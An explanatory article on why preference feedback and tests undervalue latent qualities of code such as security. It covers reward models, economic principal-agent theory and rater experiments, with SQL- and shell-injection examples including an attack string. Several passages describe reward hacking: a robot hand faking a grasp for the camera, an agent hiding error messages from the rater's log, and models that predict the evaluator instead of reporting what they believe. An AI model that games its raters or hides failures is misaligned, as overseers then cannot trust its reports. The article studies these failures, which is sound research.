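# Preference feedback and qualities whose benefits never become visible

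## Preference feedback and what a rater can see

Preference feedback is people's judgments of an AI model's outputs. Usually a person, called a rater, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one; sometimes the rater judges a single answer. Raters may be paid contractors or ordinary chatbot users. Developers use their judgments to train and compare models.

Preference feedback suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success. It relies on people often being able to recognise a good answer well before they could produce one. But a rater judges what is on the screen in the time available, and some of what a user needs doesn't appear there. A program that is secure, robust to odd inputs, or easy to alter two years later can look the same as one that is none of these. Code is the best place to test whether raters, and the models trained on their choices, give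 such qualities too little weight, because an engineer can attack a program and count the successful attacks without consulting the rater.

### From two outputs to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the procedure on simulated robots and Atari games. People compared pairs of video clips, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and a second network learned to behave in ways the first would score highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea at OpenAI to the language model GPT-3. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

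To train a language model on preference feedback, developers start with one that already follows instructions to some extent and have it generate several outputs for each prompt. A rater then ranks the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Finally, the language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. At this stage, the reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

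Companies now also collect such choices from their users. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes chatbots that show a user two answers side by side and others that offer a thumbs up or down. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, since the user only has to prefer it to the other answer shown.

To turn choices into scores, reward models usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an accompanying course, derives it from a simple assumption: each output has some positive strength p, and output A beats output B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, which may be any number, then divide top and bottom by the strength of A:

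P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give A an even chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts who will win. During training, the penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

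A quality that never affects raters' choices gets no weight. Suppose a program's score is a × (how well it visibly works) + b × (how secure it is), and training fits a and b. Take a thousand pairs in which both programs work equally well but only one is secure, and the raters cannot tell which. The secure program wins about 500 times. A positive b would predict more wins than that and a negative b fewer, so the best fit is b = 0. Letting raters declare a tie does not help. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, a rater could mark two clips as equally good, and the data then recorded half a vote for each, which is evidence that their scores should be equal. The procedure excluded only pairs that the rater marked as impossible to compare.

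A quality with zero weight in the reward is not itself penalized. RLHF normally subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and at the exact optimum of that combined objective, two outputs with the same score keep the relative odds they had at the start. If the starting model wrote secure and insecure versions of a program equally often, and both versions score the same, the trained model will also write them equally often. But if the insecure version has some small visible advantage, such as being shorter, training will favor it because the reward gives no credit for security. Formal work on unobserved qualities examines how far this effect can go. Training can also improve security by accident, if secure programs happen to be tidier and raters like tidy code. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the score more generally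 as representing whatever aspects of an output the rater was actually using.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case in which researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with a person watching on a screen and judging whether it had succeeded. The person saw the scene from only one camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues for depth, which changed what the rater could see but left the learning method the same.

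### Two login functions

It is harder to show raters what they need to see when they are judging code. Suppose a user asks a model for a function that checks a name and a password against a database, and the model offers two versions. *IDS00-J. Prevent SQL injection*, one of the Java coding rules published by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), contains such a pair. A database receives its instructions as text. The unsafe function pastes whatever the visitor typed as a name into that text. The safe function sends the instruction with a placeholder and passes the name separately, so the database treats it as a name no matter what it contains. In a demonstration, both functions admit a visitor with the right password and refuse one with the wrong password.

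A visitor can carry out an injection attack by typing `validuser' OR '1'='1` into the name field. In the unsafe function, the quotation mark after "validuser" closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of its instructions. It looks for a record in which the name is validuser, or in which 1 equals 1 and the password matches. The first condition is enough, so the visitor gets in as validuser with any password.

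Some of what matters about these functions is visible functionality, such as whether the right password works and whether the error message makes sense. A rater can confirm this by reading the output or running it briefly.

The injection hole takes effort or expertise to see. A programmer who has met the pattern before may spot the pasted name in seconds, and anyone who thinks to test for it can type a stray quotation mark into the form and see what happens. SEI also prints a third function that uses Java's PreparedStatement, the tool meant to prevent injection, but still pastes the name into the query text, so the attack works anyway. A rater who had learned only to look for PreparedStatement would miss the hole.

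Other qualities show only when the code is used or changed. If a customer called O'Brien signs up, the apostrophe breaks the database command, so the unsafe function fails even though nobody is attacking it. If the company changes its database, whoever rewrites the function learns how well it was organised. An expert can guess at these qualities when rating the code, but can confirm them only much later.

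The main benefit of the safe function may never be visible. If somebody tries the trick, the database finds no user with that peculiar name, and the visitor gets an ordinary refusal. The owner notices nothing, whether or not anyone tries. West (2008) makes this point in *The Psychology of Security*, a survey of research on how computer users think about risk: "The reward for being more secure is that nothing bad happens." People in management make a similar complaint, which Repenning and Sterman (2001) used as the title of their article on why companies' improvement programmes so often fail, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*.

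Economists have long sorted goods along similar lines. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives petrol as an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows; clothes as a search good, which the buyer must inspect; and wine as an experience good, which the buyer can judge only by drinking it. With a credence good, such as a car repair, the buyer may not know even afterwards whether the quality was right. How much a buyer can judge depends on their expertise. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that a patient with medical training may be able to judge whether a proposed treatment is necessary. A latent quality is one that matters to the user but that the rater cannot confirm by reading the output or running it briefly, so a quality of code that is latent for a casual user may be visible to a security engineer.

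### When a quality counts as undervalued

A rater who picks the unsafe function has not necessarily made a mistake. Someone who wants a script to sort test data on their own laptop, with no outside users or sensitive data, loses nothing if the script is open to injection, and may reasonably prefer the shorter version. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model of expert services likewise assumes that quality beyond what the customer needs adds no value. For example, replacing a car's engine is wasteful if an adjustment would have fixed the car.

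The fair standard is therefore the rater's informed preference, which is what the same person would choose if they knew the relevant facts and consequences. Raters undervalue a quality when their actual choices give it less weight than their informed choices would, so that b is below the value that would fit the informed choices. For the throwaway script, that value may well be zero.

This definition is somewhat awkward to apply because contractors judge on behalf of users they never meet, so the relevant facts include what those users will do with the output. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors might misread what a prompt's writer wanted. Early in the project, they also asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the output would eventually be used. Deferred and conditional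 harm is thus hard to rate even when raters are asked about it directly.

Harm to other people is a different problem. If the login function leaks customers' records, the customers suffer, but a rater may know this and not care. That rater's preference is informed even though it ignores the customers, so by the standard of informed preference the rater has not undervalued security. We may still think the outcome is bad, but better information would not change it.

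Nobody can observe an informed preference directly. Researchers can approximate one by telling raters about the security hole, showing them what happened later, or asking an expert instead. Asking an expert is the loosest approximation, since a security specialist may care more about security than even a well-informed user would.

### Why a rater might pass over security

A rater's choice could look indifferent for several different reasons. The simplest is inattention, where the rater would recognise the pasted name but does not look for it. West describes people as "cognitive misers" who give few decisions their full attention and treat security as an interruption to what they were trying to do. Ratings can also be very quick. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, which is reasonable for clips of one or two seconds but would be far too short for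 a login function. If inattention is the cause, more time or an explicit instruction to check for security should help.

Neither will help a rater who lacks the ability to see the fault. In that case, the feedback has to come from a rater with more expertise or from a verifier, which is a procedure, such as a test or a trial attack, that checks the property without relying on a person to notice the fault.

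A third rater sees the hole but misjudges its consequences. West reports that people tend to think they are less at risk than others, and that they rarely learn from insecure choices because the consequences may take days, weeks or months to arrive, if they arrive at all. West also cites an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which 64% of respondents preferred a coin toss for a loss of $10 to a certain loss of $5, and suggests that users gamble in the same way when the secure option means giving up what they wanted. The natural remedy for poor foresight is to show the rater the consequences, real or simulated, before asking for a judgment.

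West was writing about people protecting their own computers, so the analogy with raters is imperfect. A rater comparing two finished functions that do the same job gives up no convenience by choosing the safe one, though checking which one is safe takes effort. But a rater working as a contractor will never suffer the attack, and so has even less chance to learn from it than West's users do.

In other cases the rater really doesn't care about the quality, as with the throwaway script, and the feedback needs no correction. If the rater doesn't care about harm to others, the remedy is a rule about what code must do.

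The cause cannot be identified from the choices alone. Any of these causes can leave the secure function winning about half the time, and all of them then lead to the same b. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that a choice is not the same thing as a preference, and the login functions illustrate this. Agreement between raters is not enough to identify the cause either. The contractors who trained InstructGPT, the model of Ouyang and colleagues, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but people who overlook the same thing can still agree. Separating the causes requires changing the instructions, the raters or the information they have.

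### Automatic tests

For code, raters provide only part of the feedback, because a computer can run a program and check the result. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers on training models for software work, found that test results are usually the main reward where tests can run. Some developers combine the two signals by applying preference scores only to programs that have passed the tests.

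Automated tests avoid the fatigue and skimming that affect human raters, but they check only what somebody thought to write down. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal test-based reward, in which a program gets 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. If the tests try one right password and one wrong one, both login functions get 1. If another test enters the attacker's string, the unsafe function gets 0. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code. Kadam observes that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repository-level coding tasks, by September 2026, and that when nearly every model passes, the tests no longer show which code is better. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality beyond the one they set out to improve.

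When a coding model writes a login function that is vulnerable to injection, the cause may be raters who did not notice such flaws, tests that did not cover them, or insecure patterns the model learned from human code before it received feedback from either. Insecure code from a finished product is therefore not enough to show that raters undervalue security.

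## What theory predicts about unobserved qualities

An unrewarded quality declines when producing more of it means producing less of something that raters can see. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed how this happens among human workers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) for a job with several parts but can measure only some of them. If pay depends on the measured parts, the agent shifts effort to them from the rest.

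One of their examples is a dispute at the time over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may turn out more pieces of lower quality, and if the employer finds a way to check quality, they may neglect the machines instead. The neglected machine is a fair analogue of code that is hard to maintain, since today's output looks fine and somebody else has to deal with the problems later.

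### How strongly to reward the measurable part

Suppose a teacher has two tasks: basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for test scores. It is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the principal's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the teacher's cost of doing a little more of the other. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it. The bonus also shrinks if test scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk.

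In this example, both gains are 1. If the tasks do not affect each other's cost, C₁₂ is zero and the formula gives 1. If they compete and the ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.5, it gives 0.5. At a ratio of 1 it gives 0, so the school should pay no bonus for test scores even though basic skills are worth teaching. But if work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and a ratio of −0.5 gives 1.5. The hidden task is then a reason to reward the measured one more. Economists call competing tasks substitutes and mutually helpful ones complements.

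Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract for a home renovation can be a fixed fee with no bonuses, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. In their model, the homeowner can easily check whether the builder finished on time but cannot measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder will put in some hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided, so any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to spend all of them on finishing on time.

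Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the argument to rewards for AI systems. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers. They suggest that the developer may need to weaken the reward for speed, or sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. The analogy is incomplete because the builder on a fixed fee still does some work out of personal inclination, and it isn't obvious what plays that part in a trained model. The nearest equivalent is probably whatever good habits the model had before the reward was applied.

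### A reward that covers J of L attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much damage an incomplete reward can do. In its model, a person's utility rises with every attribute of the world they value, but the reward covers only some of those attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Lowering an unrewarded attribute doesn't reduce the system's reward, and it frees resources for a rewarded one. If the optimization converges, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum.

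That need not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can bring this about, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute is then worth less, while the sacrifices continue.
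- At least one unrewarded attribute can fall low enough. If every attribute has a tolerable minimum, the loss has a limit.

Their illustration is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each has a numerical level, and utility is the sum of the four levels, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 each while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, all four reach 5, and the total rises to 20. The reward is still rising at that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

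Somebody who checked this system halfway through would have concluded that the reward worked well. Code could follow the same course, with early training making programs more useful overall even as they become less secure. Whether the eventual loss is severe depends on how bad the worst case is. Having no security at all would do little harm in a script that sorts test data on a laptop, but a great deal in a bank's login function.

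### Wang and Huang's model of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, combine the economists' agent with the incomplete reward. Their main result rests on four axioms: an output has N qualities, where N is at least two; the evaluation covers only K of them, fewer than N; training makes the model's behaviour respond to the evaluation; and the model has a limited amount of effort, B, to divide among the qualities. A fifth axiom, about tools, comes in later.

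Each quality has a true value to the user, w, and a weight in the reward, r. The model behaves as if it were maximising a sum in which each quality has an effective weight:

- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers the quality
- (1 − λ)w if it does not

The alignment gap, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the user's real priorities, which the model may have partly learned. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation. More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns.

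Wang and Huang's main proposition is that the model never puts more effort into an uncovered quality than would be best for the user, and usually puts in less. The total value of the output is therefore below what the same effort could have achieved. This happens because effort shifts from qualities with a low D to qualities with a high D, where D is what they call the distortion index, a quality's effective weight divided by its true value w. D is 1 − λ for every uncovered quality and higher for every covered one, because the reward adds to the effective weight of covered qualities.

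Take two qualities of a program, functionality and security, which the user values equally, so w = 1 for both. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, and let the total effort be 1. The best division is half and half, which gives √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. Now reward functionality with weight 1, give security no reward, and set λ to 0.8. The effective weights are:

- functionality: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1
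- security: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The model maximises √f + 0.2√s, where f and s are the two efforts and add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little effort from one to the other gains nothing, which requires √s = 0.2√f, or s = 0.04f. So f is 1/1.04, about 96.2%, and s is about 3.8%. Functionality, which a rater can check, rises by more than a third, from 0.71 to 0.98, while security falls from 0.71 to 0.20. The total still drops 17%, from 1.41 to 1.18.

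The size of the loss depends heavily on λ:

| Alignment gap λ | Security's share of effort | Total value | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.41 | none |
| 0.2 | 39% | 1.41 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.34 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 3.8% | 1.18 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 1.05 | 26% |

Wang and Huang do not estimate λ for any real model, and leave experiments to future work, so 0.8 is only an illustration.

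They also state that a covered quality gets too much effort only if its D is above 1. The example contradicts this, because functionality has a D of exactly 1 and its share of effort still almost doubles. The effort taken from security has to go to other qualities. Only the size of D relative to the other qualities matters, so doubling every D would not change how effort is divided.

Removing the reward for functionality restores the even split in this example, since both effective weights are then 0.2. This is a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed fee. It has no downside here only because the example assumes that total effort is fixed. In practice, a developer who stopped rewarding working code would probably get a less capable model.

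Even a little information about security in raters' choices reduces the loss considerably. If raters notice security some of the time, so that the reward gives it a weight of 0.3 instead of 0, its effective weight becomes 0.44, its share of effort rises to 16%, and the loss falls from 17% to 7%.

Wang and Huang are less convincing when they argue that a reward model with a single score covers only one quality, however large its network. By their own formula, a single score can give weight to many qualities, as the two-term score for the login functions does, so the number of outputs is a poor guide to what a reward model covers. If the weights matched the user's, there would be no distortion.

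Wang and Huang's claim about tools has a similar weakness. Under their fifth axiom, each tool a model can use adds a quality to get right, and many pairs of tools add another, because the model must also combine them correctly. If every pair counts, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 100 tools bring 5,050. With one check per tool, coverage falls from 18% to 2%. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that reward hacking then grows without bound, as they conclude. In a version of the worked example with many equally valued qualities, the same λ and a reward weight of 1 on each covered quality, the loss is 17% when the evaluation covers half of them. It peaks at about 25% when the evaluation covers a sixth, which is enough to pull effort away from the many qualities it misses. When the evaluation covers one in a hundred, the loss is under 7%, because so few rewarded qualities, each with diminishing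 returns, receive only a fifth of the effort.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In these models, the evaluation leaves out some qualities. But a rater usually forms some opinion about what they can't see, and an AI model can learn to influence that opinion. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that the rater sees only some of the evidence, imagines what might have produced it, and chooses the output with the higher expected value. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it rewards outputs for how good the rater believes they are.

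In one example, an AI agent installs software by typing commands, and the rater reads only a log of the results. One task is to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without this instruction. If it fails, the log shows an error unless the agent added the instruction, in which case the log doesn't mention CUDA at all.

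If the log shows nothing about CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the installation failed or the agent never tried it. A trusting rater assumes that the agent skipped the step, and penalises this less than a visible failure. Hiding errors then does not lower the score after a success and raises it after a failure, so training favours it. If the rater is suspicious enough, training no longer favours hiding errors. When Lang and colleagues simulated the task, the agent's behaviour switched at the level of suspicion they had calculated.

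A rater's suspicion can also distort what the agent learns. In another task, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log shows nothing for NumPy if its installation succeeds, but the agent can turn on detailed logging, which produces pages of output that the rater would rather not read. A rater who suspects that the missing output means the agent skipped the work will score the long log higher. The agent therefore learns to turn on detailed logging, even though the user is better off without it.

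Lang and colleagues call hiding the errors "deceptive inflation" and the needless log "overjustification". Both definitions compare the trained model with one that is truly best for the rater. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the trained model's work by more, on average, and the work looks better as a result. This can happen without any intention to deceive. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the trained model's work by less, but the work is worse.

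They prove that if the model that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best model does not look best, then the best-looking model's work has a higher average overestimate of its quality than the truly best model's, a lower average underestimate, or both. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.) The gap between how good the work looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This gap is larger for the best-looking model because its work looks better than the truly best model's but is worse.

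Both failures have plausible counterparts in ordinary code. SEI's vulnerable function that uses PreparedStatement would be a case of deceptive inflation if a rater scored it as safe. Overjustification might appear as long comments about security, or repeated checks that do nothing, which reassure the rater but make the program harder to maintain. Strictly, the theory concerns facts the rater cannot see. Here the rater can see the whole function but fails to understand it, which would affect the score in much the same way.

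More feedback of the same kind does not always fix this. Even a developer who knew exactly what raters believed could not always recover what they value. In the CUDA task, a success with hidden errors and a success without them produce identical logs. Raters' choices reveal only an average value for the two, so a reward that strongly favours hiding errors can fit the choices as well as the correct one. Knowing the beliefs helps in some cases. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never chose the best available action, while a version given the simulated rater's beliefs chose it in three. Real raters' beliefs are much harder to write down. Developers can instead change what raters observe, for instance by waiting until the consequences appear, an approach that has its own theory.

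Another possible solution is to ask the model, which may know that its code is unsafe even when the rater does not. Researchers call getting a truthful answer eliciting latent knowledge. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about training a model to answer such questions with feedback from an evaluator who can be wrong. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the model can learn, a model capable enough to give the best-scoring answer in every situation will predict the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting what it believes. Even if the feedback during training contains no errors, training may still produce a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict, provided the evaluator would make mistakes on other questions.

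Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with code. An engineer labels simple programs as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A model that reports whether the code is correct and a model that predicts the engineer's label behave identically on these programs. They differ only on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. The result for error-free feedback is that training may produce the dishonest model, the one that predicts the label, if nothing in the training favors one capable model over the other. This does not imply that the dishonest model is likely, but it does mean that good answers on programs the engineer can check are weak evidence about the model's answers on the rest.

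### How well the assumptions fit code

The most alarming results depend on strong optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case arises when a system pursues an incomplete reward to its limit, and RLHF normally stops well short of that, partly because it penalises moving away from the starting model. They also prove that any small enough increase in the reward benefits the person, provided that the reward covers the attributes that currently give the person the most utility for the resources they use and that the system wastes nothing. A developer can therefore continue to make progress by revising the reward as priorities shift. Increasing the reward is also safe if the system leaves the unrewarded attributes unchanged, though for code this would require some way to check that security had not declined.

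The fixed budget is harder to interpret, because nothing in a language model corresponds exactly to a teacher's working day. The closest equivalents are the amount of text it can generate before it must answer, the number of steps a coding agent may take, and perhaps the capacity of the network. The budget hardly matters for the two login functions, because a placeholder takes no more effort to write than a pasted name. It matters more for work such as tracing where user input travels through a large program, or reorganising old code before adding to it, because this work leaves fewer steps for the feature the user asked for.

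A larger budget also raises the effort on every quality, including the neglected ones. In the worked example, security gets 3.8% of the effort whatever the total. If the total grows thirteenfold, security gets as much effort as it would have if the original budget had been divided in the best way, with half going to security. The theory therefore predicts that security will be worse than it could have been, which is compatible with the finding that security rises with capability. A study that only tracks security from one model to the next cannot test this prediction.

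The discussion so far has mostly treated qualities as substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their simpler model, in which all tasks draw on one pool of attention, rules out complements. Wang and Huang allow that effort on a visible quality may also improve a hidden one, but argue that the hidden quality still gets too little effort unless it is perfectly correlated with something the evaluation covers.

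A small change to the example shows that this is too strong. Suppose that a tenth of the effort put into functionality also counts towards security, perhaps because understanding a program well enough to make it work reveals some of its security flaws. The loss falls from 17% to 9%. If half the effort counts, the loss disappears. In that case the model puts all its effort into functionality, and so would a developer who valued security fully, because that effort serves both purposes. Security is then 0.71, the same as under the even split in the original example.

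In code, security can complement the qualities a rater sees or conflict with them. Using a placeholder in a database query blocks injection attacks and also lets a customer called O'Brien sign up, so a rater who tries a few names with apostrophes will reward the secure function without thinking about attackers. Locking an account after several wrong passwords makes guessing harder for an attacker, but a rater who mistypes a password while testing the program may see only a nuisance. A reward based on that rater's choices would discourage security even if effort were unlimited.

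In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, whether rewarding a measurable quality helps or harms an unobserved one depends on whether work on the first makes the second easier or harder. It doesn't depend on whether the principal values the two more in combination, so convenience and security are not complements just because users want programs with both. Where the qualities are complements, the advice to weaken the reward for the measurable one reverses, and a developer who wants more secure code should reward working code more strongly.

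## Experiments that compare raters' choices with known quality

In the two-term score for the login functions, b is the weight that raters' choices give to security. Estimating b requires pairs of programs for which someone other than the rater has already established which one is secure. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built CodePrefBench, a set of such pairs, and had 18 software developers judge them.

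### How CodePrefBench fixed the right answers

CodePrefBench has 1,219 pairs of short Python programs with a known better version. The labels come from three sources:

- Correctness (660 pairs): one program is a human-written solution, and the other is a model's attempt that failed a large set of tests.
- Efficiency (352 pairs): both programs work, and the better one executes fewer processor instructions on a demanding input.
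- Security (207 pairs): Liu and colleagues started from code in which a static analyser, a program that inspects code for known faults without running it, had found a vulnerability. They had OpenAI's model GPT-4o repair the code, then ran the analyser again to check that the warning had gone.

They kept only pairs with a clear winner and removed the comments from the code. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the requests in the security pairs, because the original ones described the insecure program. One of the originals asked for SHA-1, an outdated method of computing a fingerprint (or hash) of data, although using SHA-1 was the fault that the secure version corrected.

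Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, and nearly all had more than two years' programming experience. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

| Quality | Accuracy | Pairs judged equal | Accuracy when the panel picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
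| Security | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

### Mostly blindness

Accuracy on security was only 59.7% largely because the panels of developers often judged two programs equally secure, and Liu and colleagues counted each tie as half right. The panels tied on 153 of the 207 security pairs (73.9%), which contributed 76.5 points to a total of about 123.5. The other 47 points came from the 54 pairs where the panel picked a side, so those panels chose the secure program about 87% of the time. They chose the insecure one on only 7 pairs, or 3% of the total.

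These developers mostly couldn't tell which of the two programs was more secure, rather than preferring insecure code. On efficiency, the panels usually did choose one program over the other and seldom called a tie, but they picked the slower program on about 20% of the pairs.

The 87% comes from only 54 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. The flaws in those pairs were presumably also the more obvious ones. If the developers had not been allowed to call a tie, they might have done no better than chance on the other 153 pairs.

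In one of the pairs they got wrong, the program had to look up a running process by its ID number. All three developers preferred the version that used os.popen, a Python function that passes the whole command to the operating system's shell, which interprets typed commands. If a visitor supplies an "ID" that contains an instruction to delete files, the shell will carry it out. This is the same kind of security flaw as in the login function. The other version used subprocess.run, which starts the lookup program directly and treats whatever the visitor typed as plain text.

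### What the judgments would teach a reward model

The Bradley–Terry formula turns these percentages into scores. If one kind of program beats another with probability w, the gap between their scores that fits best is the log-odds, ln(w / (1 − w)). A tie counts as half a win, as in the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, so the accuracies can go straight into the formula:

- correctness: ln(0.849 / 0.151) ≈ 1.73
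- security: ln(0.597 / 0.403) ≈ 0.39

A reward model trained on these judgments would therefore score a correct program about 1.73 points above an incorrect one, but a secure program only 0.39 points above an insecure one. Any visible advantage that wins 60% of the time on its own, such as a tidier layout, would cancel the credit for security. If the two gaps add up, a correct but insecure program would score 1.34 points above a secure but incorrect one and win 79% of the time.

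A developer could discard the ties. The gap for security would then be ln(47 / 7), or about 1.90, nearly five times as large. But the reward model would learn only from the flaws that raters saw. Whether it would recognise the others depends on how well it generalises, which cannot be determined from the raters' data.

Even 0.39 is probably too high an estimate for ordinary preference feedback, because these raters knew they were judging security. According to the project page for *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, the developers and the models judged each set of pairs by the same criterion. A chatbot user choosing between two answers isn't told to consider security. Because the developers were asked only about security, they also didn't have to weigh it against other qualities. The experiment therefore measured whether they could see a difference in security, but not how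 much they would have cared about it.

The developers took their time, spending about nine minutes on each efficiency or security pair and just under seven on each correctness pair. None of them reported low confidence in any category. For security, 81% of the confidence ratings were "high" and the rest "very high", so a company cleaning its data by dropping the answers raters felt unsure about would have dropped none of these. The developers were more confident about correctness partly because, according to their notes, they could test it by hand, whereas efficiency and security required specialist knowledge.

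One weakness of the security result is that the right answers came from a static analyser. An analyser looks for patterns that are usually dangerous, and it may flag SHA-1 even where the hash only helps to find duplicate files and nobody would gain by forging one. In such a case, "equally secure" is a good answer. But it would take many false alarms to explain the result. If a quarter of the 207 labels were wrong in this way and the developers called a tie on every one of them, they would still have tied on 101 of the remaining 155 pairs, or 65%. Several language models also agreed with the analyser on more than 95% of the pairs, so most of the differences were at least detectable from the text.

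### Asking reviewers to look for security

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether telling code reviewers to look for security problems helps. In code review, one developer checks another's changes before they go into a product. The 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years' professional experience, reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a web service.

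Braz and colleagues planted two vulnerabilities in the program. When a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, a hash method that attackers can break quickly. Any reviewer can spot the logging flaw by reading the code attentively, but is unlikely to spot the MD5 flaw without already knowing that MD5 is weak.

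Each participant received one of four sets of instructions at random:

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Review it for security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

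Braz and colleagues report that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. The figure compares odds, which are finds divided by misses. Across the two flaws, reviewers who weren't asked had 8 finds and 58 misses, while the other three groups together had 127 finds and 107 misses. The odds rose from 0.14 to 1.19, a little over eightfold. The proportion found rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, which is still a very large effect for one sentence of instruction.

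The checklists did not significantly improve detection, even though both included items that pointed to the planted flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Only three more people found the MD5 flaw with the short checklist than with the plain request.

Participants who received no security instruction most often said they missed the password in the log because they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code, and missed the problem with MD5 because they lacked knowledge. The instruction made the first reason much less common. Among participants who received it without a checklist, only one blamed a focus on other matters for missing the password. But the instruction could not supply the missing knowledge about MD5, and one reviewer who had both the instruction and a checklist still judged MD5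 a good choice because they had not known how vulnerable it was.

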